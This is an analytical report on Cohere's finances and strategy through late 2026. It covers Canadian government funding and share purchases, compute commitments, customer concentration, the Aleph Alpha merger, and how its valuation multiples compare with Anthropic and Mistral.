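The Canadian government pays part of Cohere's costs. In December 2024 it promised the company up to C$240 million (about US$170 million), according to Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024). This funding is separate from the $240 million of ARR, but the two are easy to confuse. Asplund lists the funding as "$240M" in a note whose other amounts are in US dollars.

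The money was the first award from a C$2 billion federal programme to give Canadian companies and researchers more computing power. The department expected it to help Cohere raise enough private capital to persuade its partners to build a multibillion-dollar data centre that would open in 2025. The Logic reported that CoreWeave, the cloud provider that uses North for customer support, took on the construction. Gomez said that the site would allow Cohere "to train our next models here in Canada". According to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Nvidia-backed AI firm teams up with CoreWeave for Canada's new data centre*, Cohere also planned to invest heavily in the project. Other AI companies would be able to use some of the capacity.

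The Government of Canada (2025) finalised the award in March 2025 and put the cost of Cohere's project at C$725 million. Taxpayers therefore cover at most a third. Cohere and its investors have to provide the other C$485 million (about $340 million), which is four times the gross profit Cohere probably made in 2025.

Public money of this kind isn't a sale, so it doesn't belong in ARR or recognised revenue. It can still make a company's results look better, because accounting rules can allow the company to subtract a grant from the expense the grant covers. If Cohere does this, its prospectus will show less than the full cost of training.

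It isn't clear how much of the C$240 million Cohere has received. In its entry in the German Bundestag's register, Cohere declared no public grants above €10,000 for 2025. Perhaps the government had paid nothing by then, or Cohere didn't consider the money a grant, or it thought the question was only about German money. The entry also lists a phone number that is all zeros after the country code, so Cohere may not have filled in the form carefully.

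### "Insulated" in February, building in October

Cohere claimed in the memo that it is "insulated from the speculative excesses" of the AI market. That can be true of the chips that serve customers, which Cohere adds as demand grows, but not of training, since a company has to train a model before anyone can buy it. The claim was incomplete even when Cohere wrote the memo, because the company was already part of the C$725 million project.

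Cohere also depends on the AI boom for its funding. It loses hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and investors are more willing to cover those losses when AI is in fashion. Some of its backers and suppliers are also customers. Oracle, which Asplund lists among Cohere's large customers, invested in 2023 in a deal that TechTarget's *AI model provider Cohere raises $500M, valuation now $6.8B* likened to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. CoreWeave sells computing power to Cohere and buys North. If spending on AI fell sharply, Cohere could lose sales and funding at the same time.

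In October 2026, Cohere made commitments that are harder to reconcile with the memo. It plans to train a new frontier model within a year, 智东西 reported. It also promised to invest at least C$1.7 billion in computing in Canada by 2030 and to create at least 1,000 technical jobs there. These were conditions of the federal government's decision to buy up to C$1.6 billion of Cohere's shares in stages. Dina puts the computing commitment at about $1.2 billion.

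A week later, Cohere announced more than C$4 billion of spending on research and AI infrastructure in Canada from 2024 to 2031. That total includes money already spent and probably the C$1.7 billion. Spread over eight years, it comes to about $360 million a year, less than Cohere seems to have spent on everything below gross profit in 2024. The C$1.7 billion is more informative because it has its own deadline and comes from an agreement with a shareholder.

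That deadline is the main evidence that Cohere has abandoned its earlier approach. In February it said it bought computing as demand appeared, but in October it promised to invest a fixed sum by a fixed date, regardless of demand. The $1.2 billion is ten times its estimated sales for 2025, and Sacra calls the plan a "capital-intensive commitment". The new model is also a change of direction. The Information had attributed Cohere's low cash burn to its not building state-of-the-art models, and The Logic once ran the headline "Cohere says the future of AI is smaller, not bigger". According to Telecompaper's *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE*, the new money should support Cohere's ambition to be an alternative to the leading American and Chinese models.

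The plans arguably extend the earlier model, because Cohere wants the new computers mainly for training, according to Sacra's summary of the financing announcement. Customers with private deployments will therefore go on paying for their own chips. Cohere has been arranging Canadian computing for its training since 2024. Gomez said in September that Cohere would not design its own chips, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Nichols (2026), in *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won’t get into the business of making chips*.

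Owning or controlling computers in Canada also fits what Cohere sells. Gomez argued in Fortune (2026) that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a few foreign providers and build systems they control from end to end. Cohere would find that argument awkward to make if it trained its models on computers that a foreign government could cut off. If the Canadian government invests the full C$1.6 billion, that alone would cover 94% of the computing commitment, although Cohere gives up shares in return.

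The sums are also small for this industry. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.2 billion on compute about every 11 days. This makes the commitment look less reckless, but raises the question of what Cohere means by a frontier model. Cohere can't hope to match Anthropic's spending on training, so it would have to aim for the best model of a size that its customers can run themselves.

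On balance, Cohere's new plans extend its approach to serving customers but abandon its approach to managing risk. Its gross margin could stay near 70% as long as it doesn't start serving many customers from the new data centres. But a larger share of its costs will now stay the same if demand falls, a risk Cohere told investors in the memo that it had avoided.

### The 2029 profit target

Gomez set his profit target a year before these plans. BetaKit gave the date as "by 2029" and Asplund gave it as "before 2029", which could mean a year earlier. It also isn't clear which kind of profit Gomez meant. An adjusted profit that leaves out share-based pay is easier to reach than a net profit.

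At a gross margin of 70%, Cohere would need about $640 million of sales to cover $445 million of other costs, the amount it apparently spent in 2024. If its ARR was about $400 million in September 2026 and kept growing by 18% a quarter, its 2027 sales would be roughly $640 million. Gomez's later date suggests that he expected slower growth, or that he already planned to spend much more than in 2024.

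The October commitments raise Cohere's break-even point. A thousand new employees at $200,000 each would cost $200 million a year, and $1.2 billion of computing spread over four years would cost $300 million a year. With these costs, Cohere would need annual sales of about $1.35 billion to break even. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the new computing will replace capacity that Cohere rents today, and Cohere can spread the cost over more years if it buys equipment.

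If ARR grew 18% a quarter, it would pass $1.35 billion in mid-2028, in time for a profit in 2029. At 10% a quarter, it would reach that level only at the very end of 2029, and that year's sales would be too low to cover the costs.

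## Look at who the customers are and why they might stay

To become profitable, Cohere needs its existing customers to keep paying. If it lost 20% of its recurring revenue each year, it would have to sign about $80 million of new contracts a year to keep its ARR at the roughly $400 million implied for September 2026.

### Signs of durable revenue

Retention is the most direct sign of whether customers stay. Companies report it as gross or net retention, and Cohere has published neither. Gross retention is the share of last year's recurring revenue that the same customers still pay, ignoring any increases. Net retention includes the increases. Suppose ten banks each pay $1 million a year. A year later, one has left, seven pay the same and two pay double. Gross retention is 90% and net retention is 110%, so a company can lose customers and still report net retention above 100%.

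Cohere told Reuters in 2025 that most of its revenue came from long-term contracts, and Asplund names Oracle, the bank RBC, Fujitsu and LG as customers with multi-year deals, without giving their end dates. Long contracts protect revenue, but they also delay the point when customers can decide whether to leave, so a high retention rate today would mostly show that the contracts haven't ended yet. About three quarters of Cohere's ARR at the end of 2025 was less than a year old, and a three-year contract signed that December would run until December 2028.

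Cohere has become less dependent on US customers. Asplund estimates that the US share of revenue fell from about 85% to about 55% in under a year. If the earlier share applied to the $62 million of ARR at the end of 2024 and the later one to the $150 million in October, US ARR grew from about $53 million to $83 million, and ARR elsewhere grew from $9 million to $68 million. Customers outside the United States would then account for about two thirds of the growth. But Asplund attributes the international growth to partnerships with large companies such as Fujitsu in Japan and LG in Korea, so a handful of contracts may account for much of it.

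### From 15 customers to 300

In October 2026 Cohere said that its number of customers had grown 20-fold in a year, to 300, Dina reported. That implies about 15 customers in the autumn of 2025, when ARR was $150 million, an average of $10 million each. With ARR of about $400 million, the average across 300 customers is $1.3 million.

If there really were only 15, Cohere depended heavily on each of them. Losing an average customer would have cost it almost 7% of its ARR, and losing one of the largest would probably have cost more. A few very large accounts would also help explain why growth was so uneven in 2025. Nine contracts of $10 million each would account for the whole $90 million that Cohere apparently added in the last ten weeks of the year.

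That dependence may continue even with 300 customers. The table shows how much of the 2026 total the original 15 would provide, assuming they all stayed.

| Change in what the original 15 pay | Their ARR in 2026 | Share of $400m | Average for the 285 newer customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150m | 38% | $0.9m |
| Up by half | $225m | 56% | $0.6m |
| Doubled | $300m | 75% | $0.35m |

The figure of 15 is suspiciously low, though. PYMNTS's *Startup Cohere Raises $500 Million for Its AI Model for Enterprises* lists eight companies that Cohere said it was working with in August 2025: Oracle, Dell, RBC, Bell, Fujitsu, LG CNS, SAP and Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals. The financial site GuruFocus adds the consultancy McKinsey. If all nine counted as customers, Cohere had publicly named more than half of the 15, which would be unusual for a company that sells to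 banks and governments. That same month, Jordan Jacobs of Radical Ventures, one of Cohere's lead investors, described "a fast-growing customer base of blue-chip enterprise and government customers globally" to The Logic.

Cohere's customer count must leave out developers who pay by the token, since a public service of that kind has far more than 15 users. It may include only contracts above a certain size, or only companies that use North. Cohere launched North on 6 August 2025, according to PYMNTS, so about 15 customers that autumn and 300 a year later would be unsurprising. Sacra also links the 2026 growth to new customers and expansions after that launch. If the count covers only North customers, the averages of $10 million and $1.3 million are meaningless, because the ARR also includes customers who buy only the models.

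The definition may also have changed during the year. Several companies on the August list help bring Cohere's models to other businesses, so Cohere could have counted a reseller as one customer in 2025 and each of the reseller's clients separately in 2026.

Cohere's staffing suggests that many of its newer customers are small or that partners do the installation. It added 285 customers in a year, about 24 a month. If each needed three months of setup, as CoreWeave did, about 70 installations would have been in progress at any time. Roughly 100 people work on delivery, which is fewer than one and a half per installation.

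For similar reasons, customer counts are almost useless for comparing companies. CNBC reported that OpenAI had more than 1 million business customers in November 2025 and that Anthropic had more than 300,000 that September. Anthropic's average business customer then paid around $15,000 a year, so Anthropic evidently counts accounts that Cohere wouldn't. An audited prospectus would help more than a better customer count, because accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue.

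### RBC, Bell Canada and CoreWeave

RBC, Canada's largest bank, worked with Cohere on a version of North for banking, which the two companies introduced in January 2025. PYMNTS reports that a private deployment can run on as few as two GPUs and that North supports several security and data protection standards, including GDPR, the EU's privacy law. A bank can therefore keep customer records on machines it controls and show its regulator who has access to them.

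This kind of deployment is hard to replace because the bank has to connect North to its systems, decide which employees may see which documents, and get its security and compliance staff to approve the result. Switching to a competitor would mean doing all of that again. But most of this work concerns the software around the model, so the bank could keep North and still demand a lower price for the model or ask to use a different one. Public accounts of the project describe what North does at RBC but don't report any measured savings.

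Bell Canada, the telecoms company owned by BCE, agreed in July 2025 to use North internally and to offer Cohere's products to businesses and governments from its own Canadian data centres. This gives Cohere access to Bell's sales force and to customers who want their data to stay in Canada but don't want to run servers. Bell's internal use is ordinary demand for software, but its value as a reseller depends on how many clients it signs, which neither company has disclosed.

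CoreWeave's deployment of North is the one with a measured result. After CoreWeave connected North to its customer support, the average time to resolve a problem fell from between four and eight days to between two and five, 智东西 reported. Comparing the midpoints gives a reduction of about 40%. Cohere credits North with transforming CoreWeave's support in 90 days, in a headline it promotes on *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* and other pages. But according to 智东西, CoreWeave improved its internal processes at the same time, and the published figures don't separate the two effects. The ranges also overlap, and Cohere chose which customer to write about. The result makes it plausible that North is useful in customer support, but it is weak evidence of how much a typical customer gains.

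### Customers who are also investors or suppliers

CoreWeave also sells computing power to Cohere, and it is one of several companies with more than one relationship to it.

| Organisation | As customer or reseller | As investor or supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Large customer, and sells Cohere's models through its cloud | Invested in 2023 |
| SAP | Offers Cohere's models in its business software | Invested in 2023 |
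| Fujitsu | Large customer and partner in Japan | Invested in 2024 |
| Bell Canada | Uses North and resells Cohere's products | Invested in 2026 through Bell Ventures |
| CoreWeave | Uses North in customer support | Supplies computing |
| Schwarz Group | Plans to offer Cohere's models on its cloud | Leads the 2026 round and will supply computing |
| Government of Canada | Has agreed to expand its use of Cohere | Pays part of the training costs and is buying shares |

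Cohere's funding announcement (Cohere, 2023) names Oracle, Nvidia and Salesforce's venture arm among its strategic investors. Telecompaper lists Bell Ventures among the investors in the October 2026 round. Nvidia isn't known to be a large customer, but it benefits when Cohere's customers buy chips for private deployments.

An investor in Cohere that is also a customer has an extra reason to buy, because its spending can raise the value of its shares. In September 2025 Cohere's valuation was 46.7 times its ARR, according to Asplund. If new investors kept paying that multiple, a contract worth $1 million a year would add about $47 million to the valuation. A shareholder with 2% of the company would then gain more than $900,000 on paper, nearly the first year's cost of the contract, even if nobody used the software.

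There is no evidence that any of Cohere's customers bought for this reason. A company may also have used the product first, liked it, and then decided to invest. Oracle and SAP sell AI features to their own clients and would need models from some supplier anyway. But because these customers own shares in Cohere, their contracts are weaker evidence of demand than a similar contract with a company that appears to own none, such as RBC.

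A prospectus would clear up only part of this. Companies listing in the United States must disclose significant dealings with shareholders who own more than 5%, and many of Cohere's corporate investors probably own less. Published customer lists may also contain errors. Datamation's *Canadian AI Startup Cohere Hits $7B Valuation* includes the Healthcare of Ontario Pension Plan among customers that it says are all using Cohere in production. Cohere named the pension plan as a new investor in its August 2025 announcement, so Datamation may have mixed up the customers and investors.

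### Demand for sovereign AI

Cohere's best argument for lasting demand is that some organisations can't easily use a model that someone else controls. Banks, hospitals and public agencies often have to know where their data is, who can read it and who can change the system. Le Monde Informatique's *Cohere lève jusqu'à 7 Md$ canadien pour accélérer dans l'IA souveraine* describes data location, control over access to models and governance of the underlying systems as major concerns in regulated sectors. These requirements change slowly and still apply when a competitor releases a better model.

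A second reason customers might stay emerged in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew them for everyone. Soltys (2026) reported in *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?* that Cohere then received a "huge number" of enquiries. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst said technology from one country that might cut off access is "not a foundation you can build on."

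Buyers who worried about this had no real example until June, when customers lost a product they were using because of a decision in Washington. A model on the customers' own machines would have kept running. But enquiries may not lead to contracts, and a government or bank can easily take more than three months to sign one. The ARR growth Cohere published for September therefore shows very little about the ban's effect. Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5, so some of those who enquired may have lost interest.

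Cohere can't remove all dependence on the United States either. Its models run mainly on Nvidia's chips, and it has offices in San Francisco and New York. A customer with a working private deployment is safe from having the service switched off overnight but would still need American chips to expand.

Governments are potentially large buyers, but so far Cohere can mostly show cooperation rather than purchases. GuruFocus describes the Canadian government's agreement to use more of Cohere's technology in public services as non-binding, so it doesn't guarantee any revenue. Investors expect the market to grow. BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026) reports that Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of €21 billion, and calls Mistral and Cohere the only leading AI labs based outside the United States and China. But the two compete for the same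 customers, and Mistral is the obvious domestic choice for a French ministry that wants a sovereign model.

### The Aleph Alpha merger and other purchases

Cohere is trying to become a domestic supplier in Germany as well by merging with Aleph Alpha. The companies announced the deal on 24 April 2026 and called it a merger, but a source told BetaKit that Cohere, the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha. The Financial Times reported that the combined company would be worth around $20 billion.

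On 16 September Gomez announced at a conference in Montréal that Cohere and Aleph Alpha had signed a definitive agreement. Under the terms BetaKit reported, the company will keep the name Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will become a research centre. Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, will be chief operating officer, and its co-founder Samuel Weinbach will be chief research officer. Cohere (2026) also promised to invest in both countries and adopt governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty. The deal still needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected to complete it by the end of the year. 智东西 reported that it was still incomplete at the end of October.

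Reports give Schwarz Group's promised investment as both $600 million and €500 million. These seem to be the same commitment. ServerNews' *Cohere и Aleph Alpha договорились о слиянии* (2026) converted €500 million to $573 million in September, and rounding and exchange rates can explain the remaining difference. Schwarz will also supply the merged company with computing through its cloud business, STACKIT, and is building a German data centre for 100,000 AI chips, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). If Cohere pays for that computing, some of the investment will go back to Schwarz. In return, Cohere gets a European host that isn't an American cloud company, and Schwarz plans to offer Cohere's models to its cloud customers.

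Aleph Alpha will add little revenue at first. Its 2023 sales were less than €1 million, 中财网 reported. Even if they have grown tenfold since, they would add less than 3% to Cohere's implied ARR. The data aggregator Komo expects Cohere's shareholders to own about 90% of the combined company. If that company is worth $20 billion, Aleph Alpha's owners would get about $2 billion in shares, so Cohere is evidently paying for something other than current sales. It gets German researchers, contacts in government and industry, and a shareholder with data centres.

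The merger also adds costs, since Cohere said it would bring the workforce to more than 1,000 people. Cohere had 450 employees in the spring, so either Aleph Alpha employs more than 500 people or Cohere has been hiring quickly. 中财网 reported that Aleph Alpha had moved from building frontier models to making software that connects AI to a customer's systems. People with that experience could help with Cohere's installations.

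Cohere's other acquisitions in Europe are smaller. Cohere says it has bought Reliant AI, and on 15 October it announced a letter of intent to buy AISLE, whose software finds and repairs security flaws. AISLE says that in one year it found more than 500 flaws that were listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, 智东西 reported. They included 18 of the 24 recently fixed in the widely used program curl. Cohere wants to turn this into a product called Cohere Cyber, which customers could run on networks with no outside connection. If banks and governments that already trust Cohere with their data bought this second product, its net retention would rise.

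### Rival models, free models and politics

Sovereignty matters less to a customer if the sovereign model can't do the job. The compressed Command A+ can run on two H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. At four bits per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers), the combined 160 gigabytes can hold at most about 320 billion parameters, and fewer once the chips also have to store the text they are working on. Frontier labs can spread a model over many more chips, but Cohere accepts this limit so that a bank can afford to run its model.

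Cohere replies that businesses need a model that works well with their own documents, and that a small model with good search can do that. This is convincing for answering questions from a policy manual, but less so for long tasks such as writing software, where an early mistake spoils the later steps. Weinbach said on stage in September that the merged company could be a true rival to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the public evidence for that is thin. The claims about Command A came from Cohere itself, and the CoreWeave results are for a whole support process, not the quality of the model. Customers can settle the question by testing several models on their own work, so renewals will eventually be better evidence than any benchmark.

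Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, threaten the part of Cohere's business that private deployment was supposed to protect, because they also keep data on the customer's machines and can't be switched off from abroad. OpenAI released two in August 2025, and the larger one fits on a single H100 GPU. Aleph Alpha published its own, Kolibri, in October 2026, and Cohere itself gives away Command A+. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Cohere also signed a letter that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organised in July to support open-weight models.

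Cohere evidently expects to earn its money from North, support and installation. Suppose a bank pays $3 million a year for North. If ten engineers at $200,000 each could build something similar from a free model, the bank would save $1 million a year, but it would have to maintain the system itself and answer to its regulator for every fault. Many banks would rather pay Cohere. A bank that already employs those engineers for other work would save the full $3 million, and the largest customers are the most likely to have them. This matters because Cohere may get much of its revenue from about 15 accounts.

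The frontier labs can also offer more privacy than they used to. Google has let customers run its Gemini models in their own data centres since 2025, including on networks cut off from the internet. Another method is confidential computing, in which the chip encrypts data during processing so that the cloud company can't read them. Cohere launched a public test of such a service with Nvidia and Microsoft in October 2026, 智东西 reported. This makes Cohere's own cloud products safer, but competitors can use the same technique. Customers who worry only about privacy would then have less reason to choose a smaller supplier, though Cohere keeps its advantage with those who also fear losing access.

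The remaining concern is Cohere's dependence on governments. In 2024, University of Toronto's *Nvidia, Salesforce double down on Canadian AI startup* noted that Cohere was likely to benefit from Canada's C$2.4 billion plan for AI. The government has since subsidised Cohere's computing and agreed to buy a stake. A future government could be less generous, and close ties to Ottawa may put off other countries that want a supplier free of foreign influence. Cohere can answer that most of its named customers are private companies and that its business has grown in several countries outside the United States.

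Some of that private demand may still depend on Canadian policy. The two finalists to supply Canada's new submarines were TKMS, a German shipbuilder on Cohere's latest customer list, and Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder that signed a contract with Cohere in January 2026. Saab, which announced a partnership with Cohere in March, has been offering Canada its GlobalEye surveillance aircraft. Canada expects the winners of large defence contracts to do business in the country worth about as much as the contract, so buying from Cohere can strengthen a bid. These companies may well have practical uses for the software, but a losing bidder renewing its contract would be much better evidence of that than the original signing.

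## Judge the price and the prospects of a stock market listing

Investors valued Cohere at $20.5 billion in October 2026, almost three times its valuation a year earlier. They had to set that price before knowing whether its customers would stay, because it will take years of renewals to find out.

### The October 2026 round

On 29 October, Cohere announced its Series E, the fifth of its main share sales to private investors. It aims to raise up to C$7 billion, or about $5 billion. So far Cohere has announced only an "initial close", which means some investors have signed and others can still join. Schwarz Group leads the round with the $600 million it had already promised. The other new investors are Bell Ventures, Bullhound Capital and the Canadian government, while Inovia Capital, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures had invested before, according to Dina.

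Cohere declined to say how much of the C$7 billion it has secured, but its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg the first close includes "most of it", which would be more than $2.5 billion. Schwarz and the government account for up to $1.74 billion, so the other investors must have promised at least $760 million. Cohere may not have all of this money yet, because the government is paying in stages.

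The government has agreed to buy up to C$1.6 billion ($1.14 billion) of shares, about 4.5% of the company if the round reaches its target. Department of Finance Canada announced C$240 million for computing in 2024, so the government has pledged up to C$1.84 billion in total.

In *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the office of the Prime Minister of Canada lists five commitments that Cohere made in return. Two are the 1,000 technical jobs and the C$1.7 billion of computing. Cohere must also stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, invest in research partnerships there, and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It must report regularly on its progress. The announcement mentions no penalty for missing a commitment, but the government could presumably hold back later payments. The headquarters condition evidently allows the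 second head office that Cohere plans in Berlin after the Aleph Alpha merger.

Riehl (2026) reports in *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* that some industry experts in Canada object to the deal's opaque terms and doubt that the government should be picking winners. Jim Balsillie, who once co-led the company behind the BlackBerry phone, argued that the deal undermines the case for strategic public investment. The finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, replied in effect that scale matters in strategic industries and that other countries support their own AI companies.

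The government's motives also affect how much other investors can learn from the price. Prime Minister Mark Carney said Canada was investing on a "commercial basis" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*). But the government also values jobs and computers in Canada, which an ordinary fund does not, so it could sensibly pay more per share. Schwarz, Bell and Nvidia also have business interests beyond the value of their shares, since Schwarz will supply Cohere with computing, Bell resells its products, and Nvidia sells chips to its customers. Inovia and Bullhound are ordinary financial investors, so their participation is better evidence that the price is reasonable, but neither has published how much it invested.

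### Two valuations for one round

News reports valued Cohere at either $20.5 billion or C$35.7 billion. The first figure is the pre-money valuation, the value Cohere and its investors agreed on before adding the $5 billion of new money. The second is the post-money valuation, which includes that money. The total of $25.5 billion is about C$35.7 billion at the exchange rate implied by the government's investment. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) rounds this to C$36 billion.

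The post-money figure assumes that Cohere raises the full C$7 billion. If it raised only C$5 billion at the same share price, the post-money valuation would be C$33.7 billion. The pre-money figure is therefore the better measure of what investors think the existing business is worth.

Gomez said after the announcement that Canada now had "the largest AI company outside the United States and China". Whether that holds up depends on which of Cohere's valuations is used. Mistral was valued at €21 billion, or about $24 billion, in September, which is less than Cohere's post-money valuation but more than its pre-money one. Mistral also had higher sales than Cohere when it last published a figure.

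Cohere's valuation barely changed between April and the end of October. In April the Financial Times reported a valuation of $20 billion for Cohere and Aleph Alpha combined. In September the Globe and Mail reported that Cohere was in talks to raise $2 billion to $3 billion, again at $20 billion, according to McLauchlan. By the end of October Cohere was seeking $5 billion, but the pre-money valuation was only slightly higher. Cohere's ARR probably rose by about a third between late April and the end of September, so investors were paying roughly a quarter less for each dollar of ARR.

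### Revenue multiples

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its annual sales. Investors use it to compare companies of different sizes, especially young ones, because they have no profits to compare. If Cohere's ARR grew by 165% from the $150 million announced in October 2025, it was about $398 million at the end of September 2026. Dividing the $20.5 billion valuation by that figure gives a multiple of about 52.

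| Company and date of valuation | Valuation | Annual sales pace | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, September 2025 | $7bn | $240m (end of 2025) | 29 |
| Cohere, September 2025 | $7bn | $150m (October 2025) | 47 |
| Cohere, October 2026 | $20.5bn pre-money | $398m (September 2026) | 52 |
| Cohere, October 2026 | $25.5bn post-money | $398m (September 2026) | 64 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965bn post-money | $47bn (May 2026) | 21 |
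| Anthropic, November 2026 | nearly $1.3tn on the stock market | $80bn (October 2026) | 16 |

The $7 billion valuation comes from Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025), which reported that two investors had added $100 million to the $500 million round of August 2025. One was the federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada, so the Canadian government had an indirect stake in Cohere a year before it bought shares itself.

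The multiples in the first and third rows, 29 and 52, are not directly comparable, because 29 is the September 2025 price divided by the ARR that Cohere reached three months later. The September price was 47 times ARR at the time, and that is the multiple to compare with 52. If ARR reaches $470 million by the end of 2026, the October 2026 price will be 44 times year-end ARR, which is comparable with the 29.

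Cohere's existing shares became about 2.9 times as valuable in the year to October 2026 ($20.5 billion divided by $7 billion), ignoring any shares issued in between. ARR grew by a factor of 2.65, so sales growth explains most of the higher price. The rest comes from a rise of about 10% in the ratio of price to ARR.

The multiple of 52 is only as reliable as the ARR figure used to calculate it. It would be 59 with the lowest estimate for September 2026, $345 million, and 47 with the highest, $440 million. Even 47 is almost three times Anthropic's multiple.

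#### If the price includes Aleph Alpha

Cohere was still in the "final steps" of acquiring Aleph Alpha when it announced the round, so Aleph Alpha wasn't legally part of the company. Investors knew the deal was coming, though, and may have agreed on a price that covered both companies, as the April valuation did.

If the $20.5 billion covers both Cohere and Aleph Alpha, and Cohere's shareholders own about 90% of the combined company, Cohere alone was worth about $18.5 billion, or 46 times its ARR. If the price covers Cohere alone, its multiple stays at 52, and Cohere will have to issue about $2.3 billion of new shares to Aleph Alpha's owners to give them 10% of the combined company, not counting the new investors. Aleph Alpha's sales have little effect on the multiple, since adding $10 million to the combined ARR would lower a multiple of 52 to 50.

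#### The comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company ended the day worth almost $1.3 trillion, in the largest stock market debut in history, according to Rieger (2026) in *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?*. That valuation was about 16 times its run-rate revenue.

A stock market value includes the company's cash, so the fair comparison is with Cohere's post-money multiple of 64. The alternative is to exclude cash. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Sacra. Excluding it lowers Anthropic's multiple to a little under 15, and excluding the money from the listing would lower it further. Cohere's pre-money multiple excludes the new money but still includes any cash it already had. Either way, investors paid three to four times as much for a dollar of Cohere's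 sales as for a dollar of Anthropic's.

The gap is smaller when measured by recognised revenue. Anthropic's first-day value was 37 times its sales of $35.3 billion for the twelve months to September. Cohere's sales were probably about $285 million, which makes its pre-money multiple 72. The gap narrows mostly because Anthropic grew so quickly in 2026 that its sales over the past twelve months are far below its current annual pace. The run-rate figures reflect that growth, so they are more useful here.

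Mistral's multiple is closer to Cohere's. Its valuation of about $24 billion in September was at most 60 times its annual sales, which had passed $400 million in February, and the multiple was lower if sales kept growing after that. Investors may pay extra for the few sovereign AI companies outside the two leading countries, because those companies' customers would have no other supplier if they lost access to American models.

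### The growth that would justify the price

Investors usually pay a high multiple for faster growth, but Cohere is growing more slowly than Anthropic (about 18% a quarter, compared with 23% between July and October). Cohere's investors must therefore expect its growth to last longer. That is possible, because a company with $400 million of sales can double several times before it runs out of customers, which will be much harder for Anthropic at $80 billion.

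If Anthropic's multiple of 16 is a fair long-term price for an AI company, Cohere needs ARR of about $1.57 billion, almost four times its current level, to be worth $25.5 billion.

| Growth in ARR per quarter | When ARR reaches $1.57bn |
|---|---|
| 10% | Spring 2030 |
| 18% | October 2028 |
| 30% | Early 2028 |

ARR of $1.57 billion would only give the new investors their money back. For them to earn 25% a year for three years, a modest goal for such a risky investment, Cohere would have to be worth about $50 billion in the autumn of 2029. At 16 times sales, this requires ARR of about $3.1 billion. ARR would have to grow by almost 19% a quarter for all three years, nearly doubling every year, which is slightly faster than it has grown in 2026. This calculation doesn't allow for new shares issued to employees or to Aleph Alpha's owners.

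Companies rarely keep up such growth as they get larger. Another reason for caution is that Cohere missed the 2023 forecast by 85%, according to BetaKit.

The price is easier to defend as a bet with very different possible outcomes. If Cohere has a one-in-four chance of being worth $200 billion in 2029 and is otherwise worth nothing, its expected value that year is $50 billion. Such a bet could pay off if many governments decided to stop relying on American models. Investors who think like this are predicting only a reasonable chance that Cohere will do much better than nearly doubling each year.

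Private investors also tend to get better terms than people who buy shares on an exchange. They usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to be repaid before ordinary shareholders if someone buys the company cheaply. If Cohere sold itself for $10 billion, investors who had put in $5 billion on such terms would lose nothing, even though the valuation had fallen by 60%. A valuation is the price of these protected shares multiplied by the total number of shares, so it overstates what the ordinary ones are worth. Cohere hasn't published the terms of its Series E shares.

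### From "soon" to "uncertain"

In October 2025 Cohere began to talk openly about a stock market listing. On the 20th it offered current employees the chance to sell shares to outside investors without waiting for a listing or a takeover. The company gets no money from such a sale. The next day Gomez said at a conference in London that he expected the company to list "soon".

Gomez thought investors wanted a "pure play", a company that does nothing but AI. He told Bloomberg that they mostly had to invest "by proxy through hyperscalers", the big cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. BetaKit reported that he was also open to listing in Britain, where he lives, but called access to capital the "core constraint".

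Cohere had recently hired Chadwick as its first chief financial officer. He had been acting finance chief at Uber and helped lead its stock market debut. Companies often hire someone like this before listing. Cohere has since used his skills to raise one of the largest private rounds in Canadian history, so the hire is weaker evidence of an imminent listing than it seemed in 2025.

The investor memo followed in February 2026. Bellan presented its results as groundwork for a listing, and parts of it read like a pitch for one, such as a line CNBC quoted, "Our thesis is clearly resonating in the market." But the memo went to existing shareholders, and CNBC's report doesn't mention any listing plans in it.

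Anthropic filed its prospectus three days before Cohere announced the Series E. In early November, before Anthropic's shares started trading, Gomez told the Wall Street Journal that the timing of Cohere's own listing was uncertain. When trading began after Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, he congratulated the company on X and wrote that "a very successful IPO is good for everyone". He added that he hoped Anthropic would now support "a healthy community of competitors".

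Cohere had not announced a filing by early December. It could still have filed, because companies can first submit a prospectus to the SEC confidentially, as Anthropic did.

### Reasons to list and reasons to wait

The pure-play argument is much weaker now than when Gomez made it. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in January 2026, and investors can now buy shares in Anthropic, which is larger than Cohere, growing faster and cheaper relative to its sales. Cohere would have to persuade investors that they want a sovereign AI company specifically. European and Canadian pension funds may want one, but this is a narrower pitch.

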